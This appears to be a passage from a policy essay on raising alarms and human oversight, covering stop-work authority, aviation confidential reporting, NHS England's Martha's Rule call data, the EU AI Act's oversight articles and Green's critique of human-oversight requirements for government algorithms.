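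Controlled evidence that stop-work authority prevents accidents is hard to find. Much of the research relies on workers' own accounts, as in a 2018 study by Weber and colleagues whose title begins "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". Companies sometimes publish the number of stops as a sign of a healthy culture, but that number is as hard to interpret as a count of overrides.

A ban on reprisals protects the job of a worker who stops work, but her colleagues still lose time. If a contractor earns a fixed sum, a needless stop reduces its profit, and its supervisors have a reason to discourage the next one. The site's owner could remove that reason by paying contractors for stopped hours. Some contractors might then stop too readily, but the owner also has the most to lose from an explosion.

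### Reporting a mistake without being punished for it

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. No system existed for passing United's warning to other airlines.

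The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

NASA's reporting system has received more than two million reports, so people do use it, but that total doesn't measure how much safer it has made flying. The number of reports about a given hazard doesn't show how common the hazard is either, because pilots have more reason to report a mistake if they suspect the FAA noticed it.

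Denmark provides better evidence that people report problems they had been hiding when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 it changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the aviation safety group GAIN, says that the country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Such events are unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had probably been leaving most of them unreported. However, the same law made it an offence not to report, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase was due to the protection and how much to the threat.

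A low threshold for reporting is easy to justify, because a needless report takes an analyst a few minutes to read and delays no flight. But these reports help later crews rather than the crew that files them. Protection from punishment may also do little to change decisions made in the air, since crews continue nearly all unstable approaches even though hardly any expect a reprimand for going around.

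### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021. Her parents had repeatedly told staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff at hospitals in England can phone a dedicated number and ask a different team for an urgent review if the current team isn't responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. The rule began at 143 pilot sites in May 2024. According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, the standard NHS contract requires every trust (an organisation that runs hospitals) to have the rule in place by 31 March 2027.

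*Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, gives the latest breakdown. Between September 2024 and July 2026, hospitals received 19,177 calls, of which 5,660 concerned acute deterioration, or rapid worsening of the patient's condition. Reviewers transferred 749 of those patients to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and changed the treatment of another 2,683. About 18% of all calls therefore led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

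Figures by type of caller come from NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026).

| Who called | Calls to March 2026 | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff who call are right about deterioration twice as often as families who call, but staff make only 14% of the calls. They may call only when they are already fairly sure and raise other concerns through the ordinary chain of doctors. Families lack that chain, and they found more than twice as many deteriorating patients by calling as staff did.

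Of the other calls, about 37% raised a clinical concern, such as a late test or a missing drug, and another 37% were about poor communication or discharge plans. These problems matter to patients, but not all of them need an emergency reviewer.

The share of calls about acute deterioration has fallen as the rule has spread. It was 41% in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025). Subtracting the older totals from the newer ones gives about 26% for August 2025 to March 2026 and 23% for April to July 2026. But the number of deteriorating patients found each month rose from about 210 in the first period to about 330 in the last, so staff still find people who need help through the additional calls.

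NHS England describes some of the transfers as potentially life-saving, and says early evidence suggests that the rule is saving lives. The figures can't show this, because they have no comparison group. A patient transferred after a call might otherwise have gone to intensive care an hour later, and the figures don't show whether that delay would have been fatal. SafetyNet's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* describes a three-year study that will look at patient outcomes.

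Between June 2025 and March 2026, 81% of the Martha's Rule calls about acute deterioration that had a recorded early warning score involved a score too low to trigger escalation. This doesn't mean the scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients, because the figures mostly leave out patients whom the scores caught in time. People use Martha's Rule when nobody has responded, and a high score usually brings a response without it.

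In 439 of the calls in the same data, the score was already high enough for an ordinary escalation, but somebody still felt the need to phone. An alarm that summoned help automatically might have made many of those calls unnecessary. It would have done nothing in the other 1,816 calls, and reviewers transferred or changed the treatment of more than two thirds of those patients.

*Martha's Rule and the perioperative team* (Blackwood, 2026) says the reviewing team is typically critical care outreach. These intensive-care staff visit ordinary wards, and answering a needless call may make a sicker patient elsewhere wait. So far the load looks light. NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026, fewer than two a week for each of the 221 sites. A trial in the emergency departments of seven trusts produced only 69 calls and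 needed no extra clinical staff. But averages don't show how busy the worst nights are, and Healthcare Conferences UK's *Martha's Rule* lists workforce capacity among the difficulties found by an interim evaluation.

People call more readily when a review is guaranteed, but they still need to know that the phone number exists. Those least able to argue with a doctor may also be the least likely to have heard of it.

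### What the EU AI Act requires

The human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act are meant to ensure that someone is in a position to raise an alarm. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in asylum cases, education and criminal justice, and safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act divides the oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

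Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and spot malfunctions. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines as a tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much.

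Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the system's use. It must report a serious incident immediately. If these reporting duties had applied to OpenAI's Australian breach, waiting for more facts would have been hard to defend.

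Neither article sets a general rule for what happens if the overseer does nothing. A system can comply whether it acts unless she vetoes it or waits for her approval. The exception is AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

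These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. An infusion pump with AI dosing would therefore have until the later date.

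Under the AI Act, only the provider of a system has a duty concerning awareness of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of the problem. Automation bias occurs where people use the system, and psychological research traces it partly to their motivation, organisation and work setting.

Suppose a hospital buys dosing software whose screens warn clearly about automation bias, then assigns a trained nurse to watch twelve pumps and makes her fill in a long form for every override. The provider has done what Article 14 requires, but the nurse doesn't have time to check the doses, and the form discourages her from overriding them. A regulator could argue that the hospital has denied her the "support" or "authority" that Article 26 requires. That reading seems reasonable, but the hospital could dispute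 it because the article doesn't mention workload or paperwork.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a breach would be hard to prove. A regulator needs to know the right decision to show that an overseer relied too much on a system, and in many cases nobody knows it. They suggest that the technical standards that accompany the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only awareness of it.

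There is good reason to doubt that awareness protects operators, since distrusting the automation didn't protect the pilots in Olson's research. A regulator could more usefully ask a deployer how many planted errors its staff caught.

### Can a duty of oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world that call for such oversight. He concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require.

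He also argues that if oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, requiring it lets a government use a tool that it would otherwise have to defend. Washington State, for example, allows agencies to use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if a human meaningfully reviews them. When such a tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved its output, even though she may have had only a minute to decide and no way of seeing the error.

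Green opposes handing government decisions over to machines. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all. The agency would have to show evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

The best reply to this proposal is that it also sets a default, which is to keep the existing way of deciding. Unaided officials don't have to prove that they decide well, although most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. If a court had to wait for proof that judges could oversee such a tool, defendants would meanwhile depend on judges who may be less accurate than the tool. The record of oversight is also less bleak than Green suggests. Call workers in Allegheny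 County rejected many badly miscalculated scores, and a policy that dismissed their role as a formality would have lost those corrections.

This reply weakens the case for making the existing arrangement so hard to change, but it doesn't answer the charge about legitimacy. That charge is strongest where a decision is lawful only because a human is involved. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", which might seem to let an agency avoid the restriction by having a clerk approve everything. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The AI Act is less exposed to the charge because it also requires providers to manage risks, control the quality of their data and meet standards of accuracy, even if the human overseer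 is ineffective.

Green's demand for evidence still holds despite the reply if it applies to both sides. Before adopting a tool, an agency could give its staff past cases with known outcomes, some with the algorithm's advice and some without, and include advice that it knows to be wrong. It would then learn how well its staff decide alone, how well they decide with the tool, and how many of the tool's errors they catch. If they caught almost none, the agency would have to justify the tool by its own accuracy, without citing the staff as a safeguard.
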